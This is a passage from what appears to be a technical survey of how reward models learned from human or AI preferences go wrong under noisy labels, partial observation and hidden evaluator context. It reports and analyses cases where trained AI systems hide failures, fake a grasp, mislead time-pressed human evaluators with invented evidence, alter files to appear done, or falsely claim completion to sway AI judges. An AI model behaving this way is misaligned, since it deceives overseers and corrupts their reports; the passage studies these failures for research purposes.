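so the safe option is better. Now suppose the learner has seen unlimited comparisons of each outcome with the safe option, with 10% of the labels reversed. It values the good outcome at +0.78 and the bad one at −2.20, which makes the gamble worth

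$$0.9 \times 0.78 - 0.1 \times 2.20 \approx +0.48.$$

A policy trained on this reward will gamble. But the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, so testing it only on which of two outcomes is better would not reveal the problem.

The learner would make the same error even if the true values in this example were far apart. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the gamble would truly be worth −99.1, and the learner would still value it at +0.48. Cleaner labels don't help much. With the bad outcome at −10 and a flip rate of only 1%, the learner values the gamble at +0.42, and it would choose the safe option only if the flip rate fell below about one in ten thousand. At a 10% flip rate, adding direct comparisons between the good and bad outcomes, as frequent as the others, lowers the gamble's learned value only to about +0.39.

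The choice of comparisons matters more. Suppose outcomes are spaced one point apart, from +1 down to −10, and the evaluator compares only neighbours. A 10% flip rate shrinks every gap from 1 to 0.78, so the bad outcome comes out at about −7.8. Because the rewards all shrink by the same proportion, the learner values the gamble at −0.08 and correctly turns it down. Real datasets mix close and distant pairs, so their distortion will probably be milder than in the first version of the example and worse than in this one.

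The example also depends on actions having uncertain outcomes. If each action had only one possible outcome, knowing the order of the outcomes would be enough to choose the best action, and uniform flips preserve that order given enough labels. A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can also undo the distortion by solving the equation for $p$. This gets harder if the noise is feature-dependent, so that the error rate varies with what the evaluator is comparing.

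### Policies trained on noisy labels

In 2022, Tien and colleagues tested how noisy labels affect a trained policy. They repeated their robot experiments with stochastic, myopic, skipping and mistaken evaluators. The stochastic and mistaken evaluators had the same settings as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but the myopic one was much less myopic ($\gamma = 0.99$). The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. With the stochastic and skipping evaluators, the reward models were at least as accurate on the test comparisons as one trained on the oracle's labels, yet their policies performed far worse.

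Very few wrong labels were enough to do this. The stochastic evaluator mislabelled 2.7% of comparisons in a dataset of 7,140 and 2.9% in a dataset of 52,326. Collecting more of these noisy labels made the policy worse, although the share of errors hardly changed. Validation accuracy was again misleading, as some reward models that scored 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others that had less data and scored 98.5%. Noise and distractors also compounded each other's effects, and performance dropped sharply when both were present.

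To find out where the learned rewards were wrong, the researchers compared them with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that aims to ignore differences with no effect on the best policy. The distance depends on the behaviour over which one measures it. In the Feeding task with distractors, it came out as follows:

| Labels used for training | Distance on recorded behaviour | Distance on behaviour from policy training |
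|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Oracle | 0.165 | 0.130 |

On the recordings, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, but it was further away on the behaviour the policies later produced. The noisy reward also tended to drive the policy further from the recordings. An estimate of this distribution shift rose from 4.7 to 13.2 in Feeding with distractors and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. In Reacher, it rose with the medium-sized dataset but fell slightly with the large one, from 7.4 to 6.7.

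These results are puzzling because the stochastic evaluator's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, so in theory they should have helped the learner. But the theory assumes unlimited labels for every pair of possible trajectories, and the recordings covered a limited range of behaviour. Within that range, the stochastic labels may have helped, as the smaller EPIC distance suggests, but the learner could not infer much from them about an arm spinning faster than any in the recordings. This is only a possible explanation, since Tien and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the EPIC distances are averages over just three training runs. Lee and colleagues also got poor results with stochastic labels, even though their learner kept receiving labels for new behaviour.

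Skipping, which never produces a wrong label, sometimes helped in Lee and colleagues' tasks but hurt in Tien and colleagues'. Timing may partly explain the difference. An evaluator that judges new clips throughout training will skip fewer of them as the policy improves. In a fixed set of recordings, the comparisons between two bad trajectories stay missing, so the learner may never find out what makes one failure worse than another.

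### Reward models that tolerate noise

These robot experiments are several years old and used small networks. In more recent tests on language models, some reward models performed well despite a moderate amount of random label noise, at least by the measure those tests used.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on graded labels from HelpSteer2, which have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". These labels give the learner some direct information about how much better one response is than another, so it doesn't have to infer this entirely from labeling mistakes. The researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks. The share of reversed preferences is only about three-sevenths of the share of random labels,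 because three of the seven levels point in the original direction and one is a tie.

| Random labels | Reversed preferences (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

At 25% random labels, which is close to the 10% flip rate in the worked example, accuracy fell by about four percentage points on one benchmark and not at all on the other. Moving every label up or down by one level made almost no difference. But small changes in these figures may not mean much. The RewardBench score for reasoning rose from 0.619 with 50% random labels to 0.724 with 75%, and it is hard to see why more noise would improve it.

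Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, reversed labels, which makes more of them wrong than randomly replacing the same percentage. PaTaRM is a reward model that writes its own criteria for judging a response, then scores the response. It is trained to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. With 10 to 20% of the labels reversed, its best score on RewardBench was higher than with clean labels, while the best score of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model fell steadily as more labels were reversed.

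Jian and colleagues think that PaTaRM settles too early on superficial shortcuts when the labels are clean, and that a little noise disrupts these shortcuts, so the model relies on sounder reasoning. They may be right, but they infer this from the scores and don't measure how much the model relied on any shortcut. The same noise didn't help the Bradley-Terry model, which can also learn shortcuts. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, noise made distractors more harmful.

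Prior training may account for some of the tolerance to wrong labels. Jian and colleagues also tested a more ordinary generative reward model, which compares two responses and picks the better one. Its best accuracy was 87.2% both with clean labels and with 20% of them reversed, although it took longer to reach that accuracy with the noisy labels. It had already scored 81.4% before this stage of training, so the gain was only 5.8 percentage points. The small networks in the robot experiments had no such prior training.

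At a flip rate of 50%, $q = 0.5$ for every pair, whatever the evaluator intended, so the labels contain no information. The Bradley-Terry model and the ordinary generative model both fell to chance. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered, and the recovery can't have come from the labels. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to PaTaRM's averaging of several scores and partly to ranking ability left over from an earlier stage of training.

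Neither group reports training a policy on a reward model learned from noisy labels. They measured accuracy on benchmark comparisons, which should stay high under uniform label flips because these shrink the gaps in reward without changing the ranking. Accuracy also stayed high in the robot experiments, even though the policies failed.

Jian and colleagues found another case, with clean labels, in which the more accurate reward model was less useful. A Bradley-Terry reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% on RewardBench, while PaTaRM scored 84.3% with the same base model and training data. Jian and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of eight answers from a smaller language model, and compared the picks with answers from GPT-4.1-nano. The Bradley-Terry model's picks won 14.7% of the time, barely more than the 14.2% for answers picked at random, while PaTaRM's won 20.0%.

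## What does training reward when the evaluator sees only part of what happened?

The evaluators in the last section made mistakes or changed their minds. An evaluator who reasons well but sees only part of what happened can also lead the learner to the wrong reward. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly consistent, no matter how many the learner collects.

The software assistant from the first section, which can suppress error messages, is one of the examples that Lang and colleagues used to develop their model of this problem in 2024. The assistant's policy has access to the full state of the computer, but the evaluator sees only a log. Let $O(\tau)$ stand for the observations that a trajectory $\tau$ produces. Different trajectories can produce the same observations $o$, so the evaluator judges what they saw by its average return under their belief, $b(\tau' \mid o)$:

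$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} b\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau').$$

This is the observation return, a measure of how good $\tau$ looks. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the observation return in place of the true one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(A) - G_{\text{obs}}(B)]\big).$$

The learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It infers returns from the choice probabilities as in the first section, and with unlimited labels it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an additive constant, instead of $G$. Policy training then maximises how good the behaviour looks on average, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}]$, when it should maximise the true average return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

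The labels contain no sign of the error, because they fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model predicts held-out labels as well as any model could. Labelling the new policy's behaviour would have helped with the Reacher arm, since an evaluator who watched it spin would have marked it down. It doesn't help here, because an evaluator who sees only the log will misjudge a hidden failure each time the policy produces one.

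The derivation assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given trajectory always looks the same. If its appearance can vary, the choice frequencies mix several return gaps, and the learner no longer recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. Lang and colleagues note that the result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

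### When hiding an error pays

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because the user dislikes concealment.

Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages suppressed. If the installation succeeds, the log contains a success message either way. If it fails with normal logging, the log contains an error message. But if it fails with error messages suppressed, the log contains only the entries about the drivers, just as if the assistant had stopped.

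Let $p_H$ be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this silent log. The innocent explanation is worth 1 and the guilty one $-4-r$, so a silent log looks like

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, that $r = 1$, and that the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. A silent log then looks like −2, and the three policies compare as follows:

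| After installing the drivers | True average return | How it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but training selects the one that hides them.

The two installation policies look different only when the installation fails. An honest failure has a return of −4, and the evaluator knows it. Hiding the failure therefore pays whenever the silent log looks better than −4:

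$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

At $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the assistant has hidden a failure still values the silent log at −3.8, slightly above an honest error message, because they allow for the 20% chance that nothing went wrong. An evaluator who dislikes concealment more can deter it with less suspicion, so the threshold falls to 50% at $r = 5$ and 25% at $r = 15$. The chance of a successful installation doesn't affect the threshold.

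Lang and colleagues checked this threshold in a simulation. For different values of the suspicion and the penalty, they fitted a reward to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for that reward. The policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory can look better than it is or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

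$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the evaluator overrates the trajectory, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which they underrate it. Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages over the trajectories that a policy produces. Two kinds of failure follow, each relative to a reference policy:

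- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference policy. It looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference policy. The evaluator underrates it less, but its true return is worse.

Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging them because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything or have any idea what the evaluator believes.

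Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with their adviser reporting on last week's work. Fifteen minutes would have been enough for the report, and the student leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal but does not look optimal, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that looks optimal but is not. The paper's theorem shows that if observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

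The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any trajectory, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is truly worse, so the gap between appearance and truth, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, must be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. By the equation above, that means

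$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0.$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the evaluator overrates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the evaluator underrates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ less than $\pi^*$, which is overjustification. In the CUDA example, the first bracket is 1.5, the sum of a 1.0 gain in apparent reward and a 0.5 loss in true reward.

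The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be. It also doesn't imply that partial observation always leads to a bad policy, since the policy that looks best may in fact be the best.

### Paying to be believed

In a second example, the assistant has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging now records only errors, so no message appears whether the installation succeeds or the assistant skips it. The assistant can also choose verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the user would rather not see.

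Success is worth 5 points, or $5-r$ with verbose logging, and failure is worth −1. With even odds of success and $r = 1$, installing NumPy with normal logging is worth 2 points on average, verbose logging 1.5, and skipping the installation 0. Normal logging is therefore best, but training selects one of the other two, depending on how confident the evaluator is that a silent log means success. At 90% confidence, skipping the installation appears to be worth 4.5 points and carries no risk of a visible error. At 10%, the assistant gets little credit for a silent success, so verbose logging looks best. Training switches from verbose logging to skipping the installation when confidence rises above 30%.

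Verbose logging is a clear case of overjustification, because the assistant gives up a point of true return with each success to prove that it did the work. The formal definition also covers the assistant that skips NumPy at 90% trust, because its true return is lower than with normal logging and there are no silent successes left for the evaluator to underrate. This policy therefore shows both failures at once, even though it justifies nothing in the ordinary sense.

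### Can evaluators learn to be suspicious?

Evaluators might learn to distrust silent logs. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, training selects the policy that logs its errors once their suspicion passes 83%.

It stops working if the installation has only a 10% chance of success. Attempting it is then worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator whose suspicion is 90% values the silent log from stopping at −4.4. The same evaluator values installing with errors hidden at −2.9 and installing with errors logged at −2.5, which is its true value. Training therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation and logs any errors. This is overjustification, because compared with stopping after the drivers, the policy reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

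Stopping wouldn't look best to a more trusting evaluator either. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while installing with errors hidden leaves a silent log only if the installation fails and shows a success otherwise. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping however suspicious the evaluator is, as long as the installation has some chance of success.

Changing how the evaluator votes may not help. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions, in which the second and third usually produce outcomes that look the same to the evaluator. The third action is the best, but it occasionally produces the first action's outcome, which the evaluator can recognise. If the evaluator votes for the first action's outcome, training selects the first action. If it votes for the other appearance, training selects the second action, which produces that appearance every time. No consistent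 preference between the two appearances leads training to select the third action.

Partial observation does no harm on average if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, knows how the environment works, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under these assumptions, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$. The evaluator may overrate one trajectory and underrate another, but the errors cancel when averaged over everything the policy might do. For example, if the policy always hides failures, this evaluator knows that every silent log means a failure and values it accordingly. They could also ignore the log and calculate the policy's average return directly. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

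The correct belief is hard to set because it changes with the policy. Suppose hidden failures account for half the silent logs in some recordings. An evaluator who thinks each silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure is exactly right for those recordings, but at $r = 1$ that estimate is low enough to reward hiding errors. Training on the resulting labels produces a policy that always hides its failures. Every silent log then comes from a failure, so the 50% estimate is much too low.

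New labels from a better-informed evaluator could correct this when the installation is worth attempting. When the installation is almost certain to fail, high suspicion leads to a policy that never produces a silent log, so the evaluator gets no new evidence that their suspicion is misplaced. A learner that accounts for the evaluator's belief can sometimes do better, although even exact knowledge of that belief may leave the reward ambiguous.

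### Evidence from human evaluators

The best-known early case involves a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle and fooled some evaluators. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. OpenAI presents the case as an anecdote, without error rates, but it fits the model closely.

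*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists similar cases with simulated evaluators. In one, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, which made it look as if the model had completed a checklist. Lang and Forré also point out that evaluators can have full access to something and still be unable to judge it, as when a person reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

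Lack of time can have the same effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The study used 250 questions per task, with 35 evaluators for reading and 10 for programming, and paid bonuses for correct judgements.

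The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small ones from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. For reading, the researchers trained policies on two reward models. The specialised one had learned from human judgements of answers and arguments in the same kind of task, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they based the reward only on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

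Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal. Each pair of figures compares the model before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
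| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. Lack of effort cannot explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on reading both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programming outputs. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, some of the wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on the tests.

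Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, and that the policy received only about the first 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A policy trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, even though it has little chance of learning to write correct ones.

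Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment. Their follow-up suggests that the missing text, which they blame for the original result, is only part of the explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so the new model or the reasoning step must have made some difference too. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

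In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defend withholding the passage from the specialised reward model as a way to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that many companies still have to shorten their inputs. The first point is a reasonable defence of the reward model's design, although their own evaluators did have the passage. It doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the policy, which usually couldn't succeed honestly without it. In Lang and colleagues' model, the policy has access to everything, so training could have produced honest success but instead rewards the appearance of success.

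The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. The training reward also imitated a hurried evaluator fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). A program's behaviour on harder inputs was hidden state for the reward and, in practice, for many of the evaluators.

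### Agents judged from their own records

Developers train agents to operate computers by clicking, typing and running commands. Checking by hand whether each run succeeded is slow, so they often have another AI model judge it from screenshots and a written record, which show only part of what happened on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating these verdicts as the true reward can bias learning.

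*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges do. For each of 1,019 agent runs, three people independently reviewed every step, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The researchers tested 27 AI judges, which saw the last five screenshots together with the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of runs.

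Across all the judges, they accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Two thirds of all errors came from accepting an incomplete task. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, many of which had divided the human annotators, average accuracy fell to 52%. The best judge scored 69.7%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every run. In many of the failed runs in this subset, the agent ended by claiming to have finished.

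Sun and colleagues varied the input to find out what the judges relied on. Choosing different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and reversed 11.6%. Some of these reversals are noise, since running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, reversed 6 to 9% of verdicts. Even so, the judges depended more on the agent's written record than on the choice of screenshots.

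An agent that reports on its own work produces part of the evidence the judge uses to check it. If a false claim of success makes the verdict more favourable, training on that verdict rewards the claim. The installation examples do not cover this case, because the assistant could suppress a message but could not write one. Lang and colleagues deliberately left out agents that report their own results, such as one that manages a person's savings and assures them that the balance is growing. Sun and colleagues' figures describe the judges' errors, not the behaviour of agents trained on the judges' verdicts, but the example of the robot that opened the wrong drawer shows how training can make a failure more common when the evaluator overrates it.

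A control experiment in *AgentHorizon* (2026) suggests that a judge can default to passing an agent's work when it lacks the information to evaluate it. The experiment gave Qwen 3.6 27B complete records of computer use but withheld the instruction the agent was supposed to follow. Some records matched their instruction, and others came from a different, closely related task. The judge could not tell the two apart, and it passed 98.9% of both.

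## What happens when the learner cannot see what the evaluator responded to?

An evaluator who overlooks a hidden failure gives the wrong label. Even a correct label can mislead the learner if the reward model's input omits the failure that the evaluator noticed. Tien and colleagues tested this on the simulated feeding task in 2022.

As before, a program labelled pairs of recordings by their true returns, which depend partly on where the food ends up. The researchers trained one reward model with the food in its input and another without it, then trained a policy on each. For comparison, they trained a policy on the true reward, with the food left out of the policy's input.

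| Reward used to train the policy | Success rate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with food in the input | 0.973 | 126.1 |
| Learned, without food in the input | 0.040 | −120.8 |
| True reward | 0.990 | 128.9 |

The last row shows that the robot can do the task without seeing the food, because it only has to move in a way that keeps food on the spoon. But to learn this, it needs a reward that falls when food spills. The simulator provides one because it tracks the food and lowers the true reward after a spill, whether or not the policy can observe the spill. A reward model without the food in its input gives the same score to a full spoon and an empty one in the same position, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward even though the robot could act well without it.

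The policy trained on that reward brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but didn't keep the food on it. Tien and colleagues found that the reward model put extra weight on one joint angle and two components of the action. The true reward ignores joint angles and depends on the action mainly through its overall size. The reward model also put extra weight on one component of the offset between spoon and mouth, but the reward model that had the food features did something similar.

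Statisticians call this kind of error omitted-variable bias. As an illustration, suppose each centimetre between spoon and mouth costs 1 point and each spilled piece of food costs 10. In the recordings, every extra centimetre of distance comes with 0.2 more spilled pieces on average. A learner that sees only the distance predicts returns best by charging

$$1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$$

points per centimetre. This works on the recordings because distance stands in for spills. But now take a robot that stops 2 cm short with all its food and another that reaches the mouth after dropping ten pieces. Their true scores are −2 and −100, and their learned scores are −6 and 0.

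Hiding the food from the learner produced a reward that was already far from the true reward on the recordings, whereas noisy labels had produced rewards that looked close there and diverged later. On the recordings, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.684 without the food features and 0.165 with them. Two uncorrelated rewards would be about 0.71 apart. On the behaviour that came up in policy training, the distances were 0.699 without the food features and 0.309 with them. Hiding the food also raised the estimate of distribution shift from 4.7 to 45.7. Someone who knew the true reward could have spotted this problem before training a policy, but in practice nobody knows it.

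The success rate of 0.973 is surprisingly high, because the reward model in the main Feeding experiment also had every relevant input and reached only 0.603. Tien and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is a larger reward network. Their standard network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The distribution-shift estimate for the reward model with food features (4.732) is identical to the one they list for a network with three layers of 256 units, and Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case where larger networks helped steadily. They don't state whether the reward model without food features used the larger network. If it didn't, network size could account for some of the drop to 0.040, but a drop from 0.603 to 0.040 would still be severe.

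### Same observation, different history

Some hidden facts leave clues in what happened earlier. A reward model that scores each moment separately cannot use those clues. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe the resulting problem, which they call state aliasing. Two histories end in the same observation but imply different beliefs about the hidden state. The expected reward of an action $a$ under a belief $b$ is

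$$r_b(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s, a),$$

so it can differ between the two histories as well. A reward model without memory has to give them the same score.

Suppose a robot is feeding a patient, and the learner's input shows the spoon at the patient's lips but not whether there is food on it. The robot can tip the spoon or go back for more. Tipping a full spoon earns 10 points, tipping an empty one loses 10, and going back earns nothing. Sometimes something knocks the robot's arm on the way to the patient.

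| Approach | Belief that the spoon is full | Expected reward for tipping | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 90% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | Tip |
| Knocked | 20% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 | Go back |

If both approaches are equally common, the best-fitting single score is their average, +1. A policy trained on that score tips the spoon every time and loses an average of 6 points when something has knocked the arm.

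Penalising the knock itself, which is visible when it happens, would not fix this. With a penalty of 14 for the knock and a reward of 8 for tipping, a knock followed by tipping correctly totals −6, but a knock followed by going back totals −14 instead of 0. The robot has already received the penalty when it chooses, so it compares 8 with 0 and tips anyway. When the reward is a sum of scores for separate moments, tipping can be better than going back after one history and worse after the other only if the input distinguishes the two histories.

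A reward model could distinguish the two cases if its input included the belief, or enough of the history to compute it. In practice, the learner has to compute beliefs from an imperfect model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci bound how much the resulting errors affect the reward.

Their analysis assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the expected reward under the correct belief. But an evaluator who can see into the spoon will respond to what is there. The learner then gets a mixture of votes for full spoons and votes against empty ones, and the average of these votes can be quite different from the spoons' average value.

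### Pooling evaluators who want different things

Reward models for language usually read the whole prompt and response, but they tend to lack information about the person judging the text. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the learner recovers when such hidden context affects the labels.

In their model, the value $u(a, z)$ of an option $a$ depends on a hidden context $z$, such as the evaluator's income. Evaluators always choose the option they value more and split evenly on ties. The learner sees only how often $a$ beats $b$ across all contexts:

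$$p(a,b) = P_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

Suppose 60% of evaluators value $A$ at 1 and $B$ at 0, while the other 40% value $A$ at 0 and $B$ at 10. Every label is correct. Option $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons, so the learner concludes that $A$ is better by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ at $\beta = 1$. The average values are

$$A:\; 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad B:\; 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.$$

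The minority could value $B$ at 10,000 and the labels would be the same. (Whether $B$ is really the better choice depends on a point being worth as much to one group as to the other, which is a judgement that no preference dataset can settle.)

Errors in the evaluators' choices would have helped the learner here. If both groups chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick $A$ only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the minority would almost never pick it. Option $A$ would then win about 44% of the comparisons, so the learner would rank $B$ higher, though by much less than the true average gap of 3.4.

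With more than two options, the learner's ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the $n$ options in the set:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any value to any option. The main idea of the proof is short. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every option $a$,

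$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the expected number of opponents $a$ beats under the reward model, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. Since the left side increases with $\hat u(a)$, options that win more often get higher rewards. The full proof adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a solution and doesn't change the order.

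One consequence is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Let 60% of evaluators prefer $A$ to $B$ to $C$, and let 40% prefer $B$ to $C$ to $A$:

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In a direct comparison, $A$ still beats $B$ by 60% to 40%, but $B$ now gets the higher reward because everyone prefers it to $C$. The majority could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer $C$ to $B$, which would lower the average for $B$ to 40% and put $A$ first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators who understand how the system works therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

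Their motivating example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have this preference, responses that mention the grant lose four out of five comparisons in the learner's data, and the trained chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant may not find out how they could afford college. Averaged over all users, keeping the information would be the better policy if each low-income student gained more than four times what each of the others lost.

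Pooling still produces a correct ranking if the hidden context amounts to random noise that affects all options equally, because the option with the higher average value is then more likely to win each comparison. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average values themselves, 0.6 and 4 in the two-option case. But this requires people to rate consistently, and some of the PRISM annotators did not. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each option.

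### When users write the prompts they judge

The pooled result describes the whole population only if everyone is equally likely to judge every comparison. This condition fails when users judge answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding, because a user's objectives affect both which comparison they judge and which answer they choose.

Their example of medical experts who like jargon shows the effect once it has numbers attached. Assume that 20% of users are experts, and that 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer answers full of jargon. If everyone judged answers to the same niche medical questions, jargon would win

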